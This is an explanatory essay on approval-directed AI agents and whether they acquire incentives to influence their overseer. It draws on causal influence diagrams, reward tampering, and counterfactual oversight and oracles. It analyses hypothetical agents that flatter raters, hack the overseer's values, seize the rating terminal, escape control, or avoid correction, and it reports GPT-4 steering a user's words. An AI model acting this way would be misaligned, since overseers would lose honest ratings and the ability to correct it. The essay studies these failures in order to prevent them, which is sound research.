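# Approval-directed agents: does acting on predicted approval avoid goals about the overseer?

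## The proposal: choose the action the overseer would rate highest

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it predicts a particular person, the overseer, would rate highest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect to lead to the best outcome by some fixed standard. The usual worry about goal-directed agents is that a capable system with a slightly wrong standard has reason to hide the error and resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goal. Christiano hoped that an approval-directed agent would have no such reason. Whether it would still have reasons to influence, deceive or control the overseer depends on details that his basic rule doesn't specify.

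### The rule

In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, Christiano explained the design with two characters, Hugh the overseer and Arthur the agent. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action *a* with the highest expected rating, E[rating(*a*)]. Here E is an average over everything Arthur is unsure of, including what Hugh would say. For a question-answering system, the action is the answer.

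Hugh rates the action as a whole, so he should rate it higher if he expects better consequences from it. Long-term planning therefore enters through Hugh's judgement. Arthur maximizes the expected rating, so how Hugh uses the scale also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives onto the bridge. Christiano suggested that Hugh penalize a disastrous crossing heavily and needless caution only a little. For example, if Hugh gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.995 to a detour, the detour has the higher expected rating. Hugh can also rate the choice by what Arthur knew at the time, and mark down the crossing as reckless even if the bridge holds.

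Arthur takes only actions that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves an ideal program would play. Christiano saw several ways to raise this limit. Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions, because Arthur can predict what he would say if he had hours to consider each decision, with assistants and powerful computers to help. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and a program built from billions of well-judged small steps might play far better than he does.

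Christiano expected an approval-directed agent's mistakes to be milder than a goal-directed agent's. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, will behave listlessly. A goal-directed agent whose goal was specified just as carelessly might pursue the wrong thing with all its ability.

### Four rules and two answers

A hypothetical example shows how the proposal differs from three similar rules. A user asks a question-answering system whether her savings will last through retirement. Answer A tells her that she will fall about a tenth short and shows the calculation. Answer B warns her that she may well run out of money, urges her to save much more, and invites her to ask again next month.

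| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Her predicted savings at retirement | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| Hugh's expected rating of this answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| This rating plus later ratings, discounted | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| Chance that Hugh would write this answer himself | 30% | 70% |

The approval-directed system gives answer A, because Hugh would rate it higher.

A system that maximizes an outcome, here her savings, gives answer B because alarm makes her save more. In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano contrasted two functions. The goal-directed agent maximizes a utility function U, while the approval-directed agent maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the overseer would consider *a* a good action on reflection. He thought V was much easier to define, because the overseer can score an action knowing only what the system knows, whereas scoring outcomes properly would require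 evaluating whole futures, perhaps billions of years long. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the choice by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the system's evidence, without ever learning where it is.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores by trial and error. The score for each step is called a *reward*. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The next step's reward is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Suppose a system can give a user one of two answers. Answer A settles her question and earns 0.8. Answer B earns 0.6, but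 she returns with a follow-up question, which earns the system another 0.6. If γ is 0.9, B's total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, so the system gives answer B.

B loses its lead once γ drops below one third. Setting γ to 0 gives *myopic optimization*, in which only the present step's score counts. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this setting to turn standard learning algorithms into approval-based ones, treating approval as the reward and ignoring later steps. They did so because an approval score already takes an action's overall consequences into account. For their theoretical results, they also assumed that the user knows the environment well enough for the best-rated action at each step to give the best total result. This assumption demands a lot of a human rater, and Christiano accepted the same limit.

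Imitation differs from approval because people can recognize good work that they could not produce. Hugh cannot do the retirement calculation in his head, so he would probably give the general warning in B on his own. A system that copies his most likely answer gives B, although Hugh would rate A higher if he saw it with its working. In a further essay on Arbital, Christiano nonetheless grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, and with systems that infer which action the user would prefer, under the name "act-based agents". He wrote that they share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user.

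The example exaggerates the differences. If Hugh had known how much more the user would save after a fright, and had thought the fright worth it, he would have rated B higher, and the approval and outcome rules would have led to the same action. The rules lead to different actions when the system predicts something that Hugh does not foresee or does not accept as a reason.

### Three ways to specify approval

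The system needs a way to estimate rating(*a*) before it can use this rule. Christiano considered three methods, depending on how much the system already understands.

The proposal is easiest to implement with a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. The designer asks it how good Hugh would say action *a* is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. The designer can specify a wiser overseer by rewriting the question. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014. Today's language models readily answer the question, but a fluent answer doesn't prove that Hugh would agree with it.

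A system at the opposite extreme handles only exact statements, of the form "this algorithm returns this output on this input". Approval then needs a mathematical definition, which requires defining the overseer and what it means for the overseer to reflect. Christiano had sketched such definitions but was hesitant about them.

In what Christiano regarded as the hardest case, the system learns approval from rated examples. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval and then records what happens. Hugh may enter a rating for any moment and any action, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates the learned predictor, called the *approval model*. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. He worried, among other things, that someone other than Hugh might enter the ratings.

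About a year later it had become his preferred approach. With supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from labelled examples, the scheme became "something we could literally build today", as he put it in *Abstract approval-direction*. But people have to produce the ratings, so the training examples can contain only as much reflection as somebody has actually done, not the years of imaginary reflection that a mathematical definition could refer to.

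### From a Tetris player to Google DeepMind

Agents that act on predictions of a person's approval predate Christiano's essay. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The program fitted a simple model of the trainer's ratings and always made the move with the highest predicted rating. It ignored future reward because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer already considered each move's later effects. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, when the best self-taught programs had hardly begun to learn. With more practice, those programs did much better, and one cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games of training. TAMER's short training and simple model explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits the tradeoff Christiano later described, in which the agent gets guidance early but is limited by what the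 overseer can judge.

Knox and Stone wanted a convenient way for untrained people to teach machines. Christiano wanted safety, and a rule that would still work in agents much more capable than one that plays Tetris. In 2014 he doubted that a search over opaque programs, judged only by their behaviour, could produce an approval-directed agent; by 2016 he thought it probably could. The essay reappeared in 2018 in a series on iterated amplification, his plan for strengthening overseer and agent together, in which each generation of agents helps people oversee the next.

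The idea reached mainstream machine learning mostly through what is now Google DeepMind, where Uesato and colleagues worked. Five years after their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined myopic optimization with a reward that includes the overseer's estimate of an action's future usefulness. They credited Christiano's approval-directed agents with a similar conceptual target, which they formalized and tested in three experimental settings. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) tries to salvage the proposal from the programme around it, iterated amplification, whose algorithms the essay dismisses as unlikely to work well.

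### Chatbots trained on human ratings

Chatbots are the closest thing to the proposal in wide use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

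The reward model is an approval model in all but name. The score also belongs to the answer as a whole, and in the standard setup the episode ends there: the next prompt comes from a fixed list and does not depend on what the system has just written. An answer like B, which lures the user back, earns nothing for the return visit unless the raters happen to like the invitation. (Implementations usually set γ to 1, which looks like the opposite of myopia. The setting only spreads one score evenly over the words of one answer, and there is no later answer to count.)

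The largest difference is that Arthur consults predicted ratings when choosing an action, whereas a chatbot's developers use them during training. The released model then writes its answer directly, normally without scoring the alternatives. High predicted ratings explain how the model acquired its habits, but it does not follow that the model itself is trying to predict or maximize anyone's approval.

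Training also doesn't aim only for the highest rating. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward model's score that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point, because a model trained too hard to raise that score learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert points out that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want. The raters are also a varied group of people who compare texts one after another, unlike a Hugh who considers each action for hours with helpers.

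Newer training methods depart further from the proposal. Developers now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a math problem or code that passes its tests, and they train agents on tasks with many steps. A reward for passing a test depends on the outcome, regardless of what an overseer would think of the method.

### What the rule leaves open

"Take the action with the highest expected rating" is an incomplete design because it doesn't specify which rating Arthur predicts. It could be a rating Hugh actually gives, either after the action or after seeing it proposed. It could also be a hypothetical rating that he would give under specified conditions that need never occur, such as hearing the action described while nobody carries it out. An action that changes Hugh can change a rating he gives afterwards, and researchers disagree about how much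 hypothetical ratings reduce the incentive to choose such actions.

The system could use predicted approval to rank finished actions, to govern each step of the reasoning that produces them, or only as a training signal. The 2026 essay for IDA skeptics estimates that a capable agent would need billions or trillions of evaluations, far too many for a person, so a learned substitute has to stand in for Hugh. The substitute's ratings may differ from the real Hugh's, and the reasoning around it may have its own aims.

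Finally, someone has to decide whose judgement the rating represents. Hugh today cannot assess a plan that relies on physics he doesn't know. Hugh with more time, better information and capable assistants might be able to, but Arthur would then be following the predicted opinions of a hypothetical person.

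## What would count as a goal about the overseer

A system has to know a good deal about Hugh to predict his ratings, but that knowledge is not itself a motive. An agent has a *goal about the overseer* if what it optimizes gives it a reason to bring about some state of the overseer or of the overseer's ratings. For example, it would have one if it stood to gain from Hugh being cheerful when he enters a score, or from his never discovering a mistake.

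Discussions of goals about the overseer often conflate three things. An agent *models* the overseer if it uses information about him to predict what he would say. It has a *control incentive* over him if it could score higher by influencing him. It *wants* him to be in some state if it picks an action because the action would put him in that state.

### Knowing Hugh without a reason to change him

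In the retirement savings example, suppose engineers trained an approval model on Hugh's ratings last year and then froze it. The model reflects his liking for worked calculations and his distrust of vague advice. It scores answer A, the calculation, at 0.8 and answer B, the warning, lower, so the system sends A. The score stays at 0.8 whether or not Hugh reads the answer, and even if it flatters or misleads him, because the system computed the score before sending the answer. The system models Hugh in some detail, but it can't raise its score by doing anything to him, and it doesn't choose answers for their effect on him.

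Now suppose Hugh reads each answer and then enters a rating, and the system picks the answer it expects him to rate highest. Answer C repeats the calculation in A and adds a line praising whoever reviews these answers. Hugh finds the line distracting and would take off 0.05 for it. But it also puts him in a good mood, which leads him to add 0.15 to any rating.

| | Hugh in his usual mood | Hugh in a good mood |
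|---|---|---|
| Answer A (calculation) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Answer C (calculation and praise) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Answer A leaves Hugh in his usual mood and scores 0.80. Answer C cheers him up and scores 0.90, so the system could score higher by influencing him. A less capable system might never come up with C or learn about Hugh's moods. It would send A and have no goal about Hugh, but a more capable successor would still have an incentive to influence him.

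### Control incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) made the idea precise in *Agent Incentives* using *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the utility (the score the agent maximizes) and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. A dotted arrow into the square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

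A diagram of how Hugh rates the answers he reads has a square for the answer on the left, a circle for his mood in the middle and a diamond for his rating on the right. One arrow runs from the answer straight to the rating, because the answer's quality affects the rating. Another runs from the answer to the mood, and a third from the mood to the rating. Above them, a circle for Hugh's settled tastes has a solid arrow to the rating and a dotted one to the answer, since the system has learned those tastes from earlier ratings. No arrow runs from the answer to his tastes, because he had them before he read it.

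A variable X carries a control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X as under *d*)] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent knows when it decides. U is the score from the agent's own decision. The left side keeps that decision but gives X the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. In the example the best answer is C, which earns 0.90. If the system sends C but Hugh is in the mood that A would have left him in, C earns 0.75. The two numbers differ, so Hugh's mood carries a control incentive.

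Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Answer → mood → rating is such a chain. Hugh's tastes aren't on such a chain, because the answer can't affect them. But the best answer depends on them. If Hugh preferred warnings to calculations, the system should send a warning. The paper calls this a *response incentive*, which gives a precise meaning to useful modelling of the overseer. An approval-directed agent should respond to Hugh's opinions without gaining anything from changing them.

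Freezing the approval model does this by removing the arrow from Hugh's mood to the score. *Agent Incentives* proposes the same repair for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system may gain from making its users emotional, since emotional people may click more predictably. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, it gains nothing from changing users' opinions but still has reason to offer posts they like. However, the model has to predict what users would click if earlier posts hadn't influenced them. A frozen model of Hugh has the same weakness if earlier answers influenced the ratings it learned from.

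A missing path in the diagram can rule an incentive out, but a path can't establish that an incentive exists or show how strong it is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow only allows one thing to depend on another. For example, Hugh might be disciplined enough to ignore his mood, and then the path through his mood would carry no incentive.

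An agent without a control incentive can still do harm. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that such an agent may systematically affect a person as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, Hugh might grow careless after a year of reading good answers, even though no answer gained approval by making him careless. Removing the incentive is enough only if people are hard to damage by accident, even if they are easy to manipulate on purpose. The paper compares this safe case to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart with the right pressure but survives random fumbling. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, and calls proving it for any given system an open challenge.

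### Acting on the incentive

Saying that an agent *wants* Hugh in a good mood is a claim about why it acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for such claims. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed either way. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure of the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

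The same test applies to the table. If Hugh were going to be in a good mood whatever he read, A would score 0.95 and C only 0.90, so the system would drop the praise, which means it had sent C to cheer him up.

Ward and colleagues proved that intention requires the same path of arrows as a control incentive, so if that path is missing, the agent has neither. The proof applies to an agent that maximizes the utility in the diagram and believes the diagram is correct. An agent with false beliefs about how its scores arise could still try to win Hugh over, even if it would gain nothing, and so could an agent that training had left with some other aim.

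They also tried the idea on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Told to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had mentioned bananas, but kept going when the user said "apple". Told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. A language model can evidently treat a person's behaviour as a means to an end, at least when instructed to. The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably just made the request look dangerous, but the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

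More recent work draws a similar distinction between incentive and motive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares how often AI agents take a permitted action when it would help them finish a task and when it would give them no advantage. If they take the action more often when it is useful, its usefulness is affecting their behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

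For a designer who expects agents to become more capable, the control incentive matters more than the current agent's goals. An agent may leave Hugh alone only because it hasn't noticed a way to influence him that would serve its objective. If no such way exists, becoming more capable won't create one.

### Demski's sequence

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Abram Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with two other designs. The three form a sequence, and each later design removes an incentive that the previous one left in place.

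The sequence begins with a reward maximizer, which takes the actions it predicts will bring it the most reward. Such an agent gains by seizing whatever sends the reward. Researchers call this *wireheading*, and the classic case is the rats that forgot to eat when they could press a button to stimulate their own brains. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* traces the problem to the agent's evidence. If people send a large reward whenever the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they are satisfied because the reward is sent, and no observation can refute this. The argument applies to agents that plan for reward, which a chatbot trained with rewards doesn't necessarily do.

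An observation-utility agent, an idea Demski took from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), judges possible futures by its present utility function rather than by predicting what the function will output later. The present function assigns no value to the result of rewriting it to always return the maximum, so the agent has no reason to do so. This solves what Demski calls the *easy problem of wireheading*.

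The 2019 paper on reward tampering uses a toy world to show both the benefit and a remaining difficulty. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the mistake corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward settings itself by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the settings so that both objects are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function leaves the settings alone. But if it foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third version plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

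An agent that judges plans by its overseer's present standard has no reason to corrupt that standard, but it can have a reason to keep it from changing. If the agent planned far ahead and judged every plan by what Hugh, the overseer, would approve of today, it might try to stop him from changing his mind.

The present utility function may also refer to a human. Suppose Arthur's function scores a plan by how satisfied Hugh will be at the end of it. Arthur can then score well by getting Hugh addicted to a pleasant drug, without changing the function. Demski calls this the *hard problem of wireheading*. The function has to include some definition of how much the human likes the plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition refers to.

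An agent that is uncertain about what people want may still have goals about the overseer. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that an AI told to maximize human values, while still unsure of them, may have perverse incentives even if it can learn them. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that treat the user's preferences as a fixed unknown and learn about them from what the user says or does. Under several assumptions, the only reason such an agent could have to influence that information is to make it more revealing, but it might do so by forcibly interrogating the user.

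An approval-directed agent is supposed to solve the hard problem by replacing the utility function with the present judgement of a human overseer, Hugh, who rates each action. Hugh would give a low rating to a proposal to drug him, even though he would be delighted with it once drugged. Demski saw two new problems: how to trust the learned model of Hugh's judgement, and how such a system could compete with systems that plan ahead.

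### The argument in numbered steps

The case for the design, pieced together from Christiano's rule and Demski's comparison, has four premises. A question that tests each premise follows it.

1. Arthur ranks actions by Hugh's rating of the present action and gives no weight to later ratings. (Do long-range aims return through the ratings?)
2. Arthur's choice of action doesn't change the Hugh who supplies the rating. (Is the rater really held fixed?)
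3. Arthur's approval model predicts Hugh's ratings correctly, even for the strange actions that a search for high ratings may turn up. (Is the learned stand-in faithful?)
4. Hugh gives low ratings to actions that would change, deceive or control him, unless he would welcome the effect. (Do long-range aims return with Hugh's approval?)
5. Therefore Arthur has no reason to change, deceive or control Hugh, except in ways that Hugh would welcome.

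The exception in the conclusion is necessary. Suppose Hugh wants to stop smoking and would rate hiding his cigarettes highly. Arthur predicts this rating before anything happens to Hugh, so no chain of arrows runs from Hugh's later smoking to Arthur's score, and the diagram shows no control incentive. Arthur still acts to change Hugh's behaviour, because Hugh's rating takes the action's expected consequences into account.

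Hiding cigarettes is harmless, but Arthur could acquire larger aims in the same way. If Hugh approves of whatever keeps a ten-year project alive, Arthur may gain reasons to manage the people who could cancel it, possibly including Hugh himself if he later has doubts. Short-sighted training alone can't prevent this. It removes the incentive to influence later ratings, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for their method MONA, but Hugh's present rating already reflects the long-range aim.

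Demski's discussion of bridge-building shows how a learned stand-in could go wrong. Suppose people teach a system what bridge-building is by labelling examples. The rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" will fit those labels at least as well as the intended rule. More examples don't help, since nobody can label the same case both ways. An approval model could likewise learn to predict which number will appear under Hugh's name instead of what Hugh thinks of the action, as its designers intended. The two agree as long as Hugh enters every rating honestly, but they differ when Arthur considers an action that would let it enter the number itself. Demski tentatively proposed having people judge made-up cases, including worlds in which nobody is rating anything. This would require the system to describe its hypotheses in terms people can understand, which he regarded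 as a large problem in itself.

Premise 2 can fail if Hugh rates an answer after reading it, as in the example of the line of praise. Hypothetical ratings are meant to prevent this. However, Arthur then has to predict a judgement that Hugh may never make.

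## Actual and hypothetical ratings

The case for approval-directed agents assumes that Arthur's choice of action doesn't change the Hugh who supplies the rating (premise 2). Whether this is true depends on when Hugh gives the rating, what he has seen by then, and whether he gives one at all.

An example from an online discussion of Christiano's 2014 essay illustrates the differences. Arthur can choose NULL, which does nothing, or HACK, which shows Hugh an argument that exploits a flaw in human psychology. After reading it, Hugh adopts alien values and thinks highly of what Arthur has just done. The discussion gave no figures, so suppose that unhacked Hugh would rate NULL 0.8 and HACK 0.1, while hacked Hugh would rate NULL 0.2 and HACK 1.0.

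### Four ratings for the same action

Arthur could predict the rating Hugh gives after the action. Hacked Hugh would then rate HACK 1.0, while Hugh in his right mind would rate NULL only 0.8, so Arthur chooses HACK. Under this standard, an action can raise its own rating through any effect it has on Hugh or on the terminal where he types the number. This was harmless in Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment because a falling block has little effect on the person watching it.

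Hugh could instead rate a description of the action before Arthur carries it out, so that the action cannot alter the rating. Hugh reads that Arthur proposes to replace Hugh's values and gives the proposal 0.1, so Arthur chooses NULL. But the description can still sway Hugh. If it quotes the argument in full, reading it does the same damage as the hack.

A purely hypothetical standard uses the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened, so Hugh doesn't have to read or rate anything. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate HACK if Arthur had left him alone, and the prediction is again 0.1. However, the imagined Hugh has to learn about the action from some description, and its wording could sway him just as it could sway the real Hugh.

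Finally, Arthur could forecast the rating someone will eventually enter for each option. The version of the design that learns from examples uses this standard, and there Hugh may enter ratings late and rate actions that Arthur didn't take. Hacked Hugh may rate NULL and unhacked Hugh may rate HACK, so both forecasts depend on *p*, the chance that hacked Hugh will enter the ratings.

| Rating that Arthur predicts | NULL | HACK | Arthur's choice | Can the action change its own rating? |
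|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's rating after the action | 0.8 | 1.0 | HACK | Yes, through any effect on Hugh or the terminal |
| Hugh's rating of a description beforehand | 0.8 | 0.1 | NULL | Only through what Hugh reads |
| The rating Hugh would give had the action not happened | 0.8 | 0.1 | NULL | Only through what the imagined Hugh reads |
| Whatever someone will enter | 0.8 − 0.6*p* | 0.1 + 0.9*p* | Depends on *p* | Arthur ignores this effect, but what Arthur expects to do changes *p* |

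### Is Arthur a one-step reward maximizer?

The formulas in the last row come from a dispute about whether Arthur differs from an ordinary reward maximizer. In the original essay on Arbital, Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximize its future reward. Like AIXI, a clever enough Arthur would learn that its score is whatever Hugh later types in. But Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

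One commenter doubted this because Arthur picks the action with the highest predicted rating at the present step, which makes it look like an AIXI that plans only one step ahead. Such an agent could learn that taking over the rating terminal and entering the maximum gets a rating of 1. It could also show Hugh the mind-altering argument for the same reason.

Someone replied to the commenter that a one-step agent would try to take over only if it could succeed within a single step. The commenter answered that the length of a step depends on the model Arthur has learned. For example, Arthur might immediately cut the terminal off with a network attack, spend as long as necessary gaining access to it, and then enter the maximum rating for the moment the attack began. Since the design allows late entries, Arthur might count all of this as one highly rated action.

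Christiano thought his description was basically fair. He pointed out that choosing HACK instead of NULL changes two things: the action that receives the rating, and the Hugh who gives it. A one-step reward maximizer takes both changes into account. It compares Hugh's 0.8 for NULL with hacked Hugh's 1.0 for HACK, and it hacks. Arthur takes only the first change into account. It estimates *p* once and uses the same value for both options:

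NULL: 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

HACK: 0.1(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*

HACK has the higher expected rating when 1.5*p* is greater than 0.7, which means when *p* is above about 0.47. (Christiano's comment attaches the two probabilities the wrong way round, but his conclusion, that Arthur hacks only if *p* is high enough, follows from the corrected formula.)

The comparison works only if Hugh sometimes rates actions that Arthur didn't take, as Christiano's proposal requires. Otherwise every recorded rating of HACK would come from hacked Hugh, and Arthur would have no evidence of what unhacked Hugh thinks of it.

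Christiano gave another example in which the difference matters. Suppose Hugh would normally rate action Y 0.6 and action X 0.5, but taking X leads him to raise all his ratings by 0.2. The one-step maximizer compares 0.6 for Y with 0.7 for X and chooses X. Arthur compares 0.6 + 0.2*p* with 0.5 + 0.2*p* and chooses Y, whatever *p* is. The line of praise in the retirement example works like action X, so an agent that forecasts ratings as Arthur does leaves the praise out.

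Let *g* be the margin by which Hugh in his right mind prefers NULL, here 0.7, and let *h* be the margin by which hacked Hugh prefers HACK, here 0.8. If both are positive, Arthur hacks when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *h*). A hack that only makes Hugh more generous doesn't change his ranking, so Arthur has no reason to choose it. If hacked Hugh instead gives HACK the maximum of 1 and NULL the minimum of 0, the threshold is at most one half, however strongly Hugh objects beforehand. It falls to about 0.09 if *g* is only 0.1.

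### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Arthur treats *p* as fixed when comparing the options, although its own choice may determine *p*. Suppose Arthur can predict its own behaviour and nobody else is trying to hack Hugh. Then Arthur will make whichever choice it expects to make. If it expects to choose NULL, *p* is 0, and it chooses NULL because NULL has the higher forecast (0.8 against 0.1). If it expects to choose HACK, *p* is 1, and it chooses HACK because HACK has the higher forecast (1.0 against 0.2).

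Christiano admitted that it was hard to know which would happen, and thought that lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie. He still saw a difference from AIXI, which would always hack if it couldn't get the maximum reward otherwise. He thought Arthur has no intrinsic incentive to take over, but could create one by expecting to take over. This is weaker than the essay's claim that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh. An Arthur that has met only Hugh in his right mind would probably start with a low *p* and stay there, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

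In a worse case, also raised in the discussion, Arthur predicts that a later version of itself will escape and enter ratings that favour escape. If the present Arthur acts on those predicted ratings, it helps cause the escape that produces them.

Other people can also raise *p*, and Christiano called external actors the main remaining vulnerability. Suppose that, whatever Arthur does, an outsider has a 50% chance of hacking Hugh, with the same effect on his ratings as a hack by Arthur. Even if Arthur expects to choose NULL, the forecasts are now 0.50 for NULL and 0.55 for HACK. Arthur therefore chooses HACK, and the harmless forecast is no longer self-fulfilling.

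An outsider might be able to influence Arthur without reaching Hugh. According to the essay on Arbital, if someone else can enter ratings, those ratings might influence Arthur as soon as Arthur expects them. In the most extreme case, the change in Arthur's behaviour gives the person the chance to enter them. For example, a thief plans to give the maximum rating to leaving the control room unlocked. Arthur predicts this rating and leaves the room unlocked, so the thief can walk in and enter it. If Arthur had not expected the rating, it would have locked the door and the thief could not have entered the rating.

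Christiano proposed two main protections. The first is to keep the set of options small and each action too minor to contain a whole plan for seizing control, so that Hugh can watch a larger plan unfold and intervene. But small actions are harder to judge on their own. Another commenter pointed out that Hugh can't say much about a proposal to move a foot unless he knows where the walk leads. The second protection is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. Hacked Hugh's rating then doesn't count, and both *p* and the self-fulfilling forecast drop out of the calculation.

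### Consulting Hugh at random

A purely hypothetical rating leaves no record, so nobody can check a prediction of it. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggested occasionally making the hypothetical situation real. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. It consults the person only on heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. If the system makes a million decisions a day, it consults the person about ten times, and the person can spend hours on each case.

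The method works only if the system can't predict the coin flip. *Human in counterfactual loop* is about machines that trade assets or operate heavy equipment. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano applied the same idea to machine learning more generally. After the system has made its decisions, people choose a random sample of cases and label them. A system that can't tell which cases people will check can't behave well only in those cases. If it does well on the sample, it should do equally well on the rest.

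This guarantee is about typical behaviour, so rare disasters can still happen. If a system does something terrible once in a million decisions and a person checks one decision in 100,000, the person will see such a case about once in 100 billion decisions.

Random consultation also doesn't turn an actual rating into a hypothetical one. Christiano allowed feedback to arrive long after the decision. If Arthur has already carried out HACK by then, the Hugh he consults has been hacked, and Arthur learns that HACK gets a rating of 1.0. To find out what Hugh would say if the action had not happened, the system has to wait for his answer before acting when the coin lands heads. On tails it can act at once, so the delay is rare.

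Yudkowsky (2015) had doubts about replacing a person's responses with predictions. He called an AI that follows a person's real orders a "genie", and one that follows the orders it predicts the person would give a "pseudo-genie". Christiano had argued that replacing a genie with a pseudo-genie would cause no new catastrophe unless the predictions were wrong. Yudkowsky thought this was true only if nothing else changed. For example, someone who has actually answered 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who hasn't, and an AI that predicts the answer without having had those 99 conversations may miss the difference.

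A reasonable prediction can also be badly wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, a person looks into nine barrels of red balls and says "red" each time, while the AI can't see inside. The tenth barrel holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", which is reasonable given its evidence but obviously wrong to anyone who can look. Yudkowsky considered such cases the reason to keep people involved.

He also worried that small errors could add up. If a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of questions, they have about a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 independent rounds. A system that always predicts the most likely response would predict no objection in every round. Arthur averages over possible ratings, so it would give the objection some weight. But if all ratings lie between 0 and 1, a 1% chance of an objection can't lower the expected rating by more than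 0.01.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, gave a mathematical version of the hypothetical standard for *oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would manipulate its readers into releasing it, and release would bring it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer.

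Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally triggers an *erasure*. The answer then stays hidden from people, and an automated system waits for the true outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

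R = I × S(F, *o*).

Here F is the quantity the oracle is asked to predict, such as a share price in three months, and *o* is the oracle's answer. I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − *o*)².

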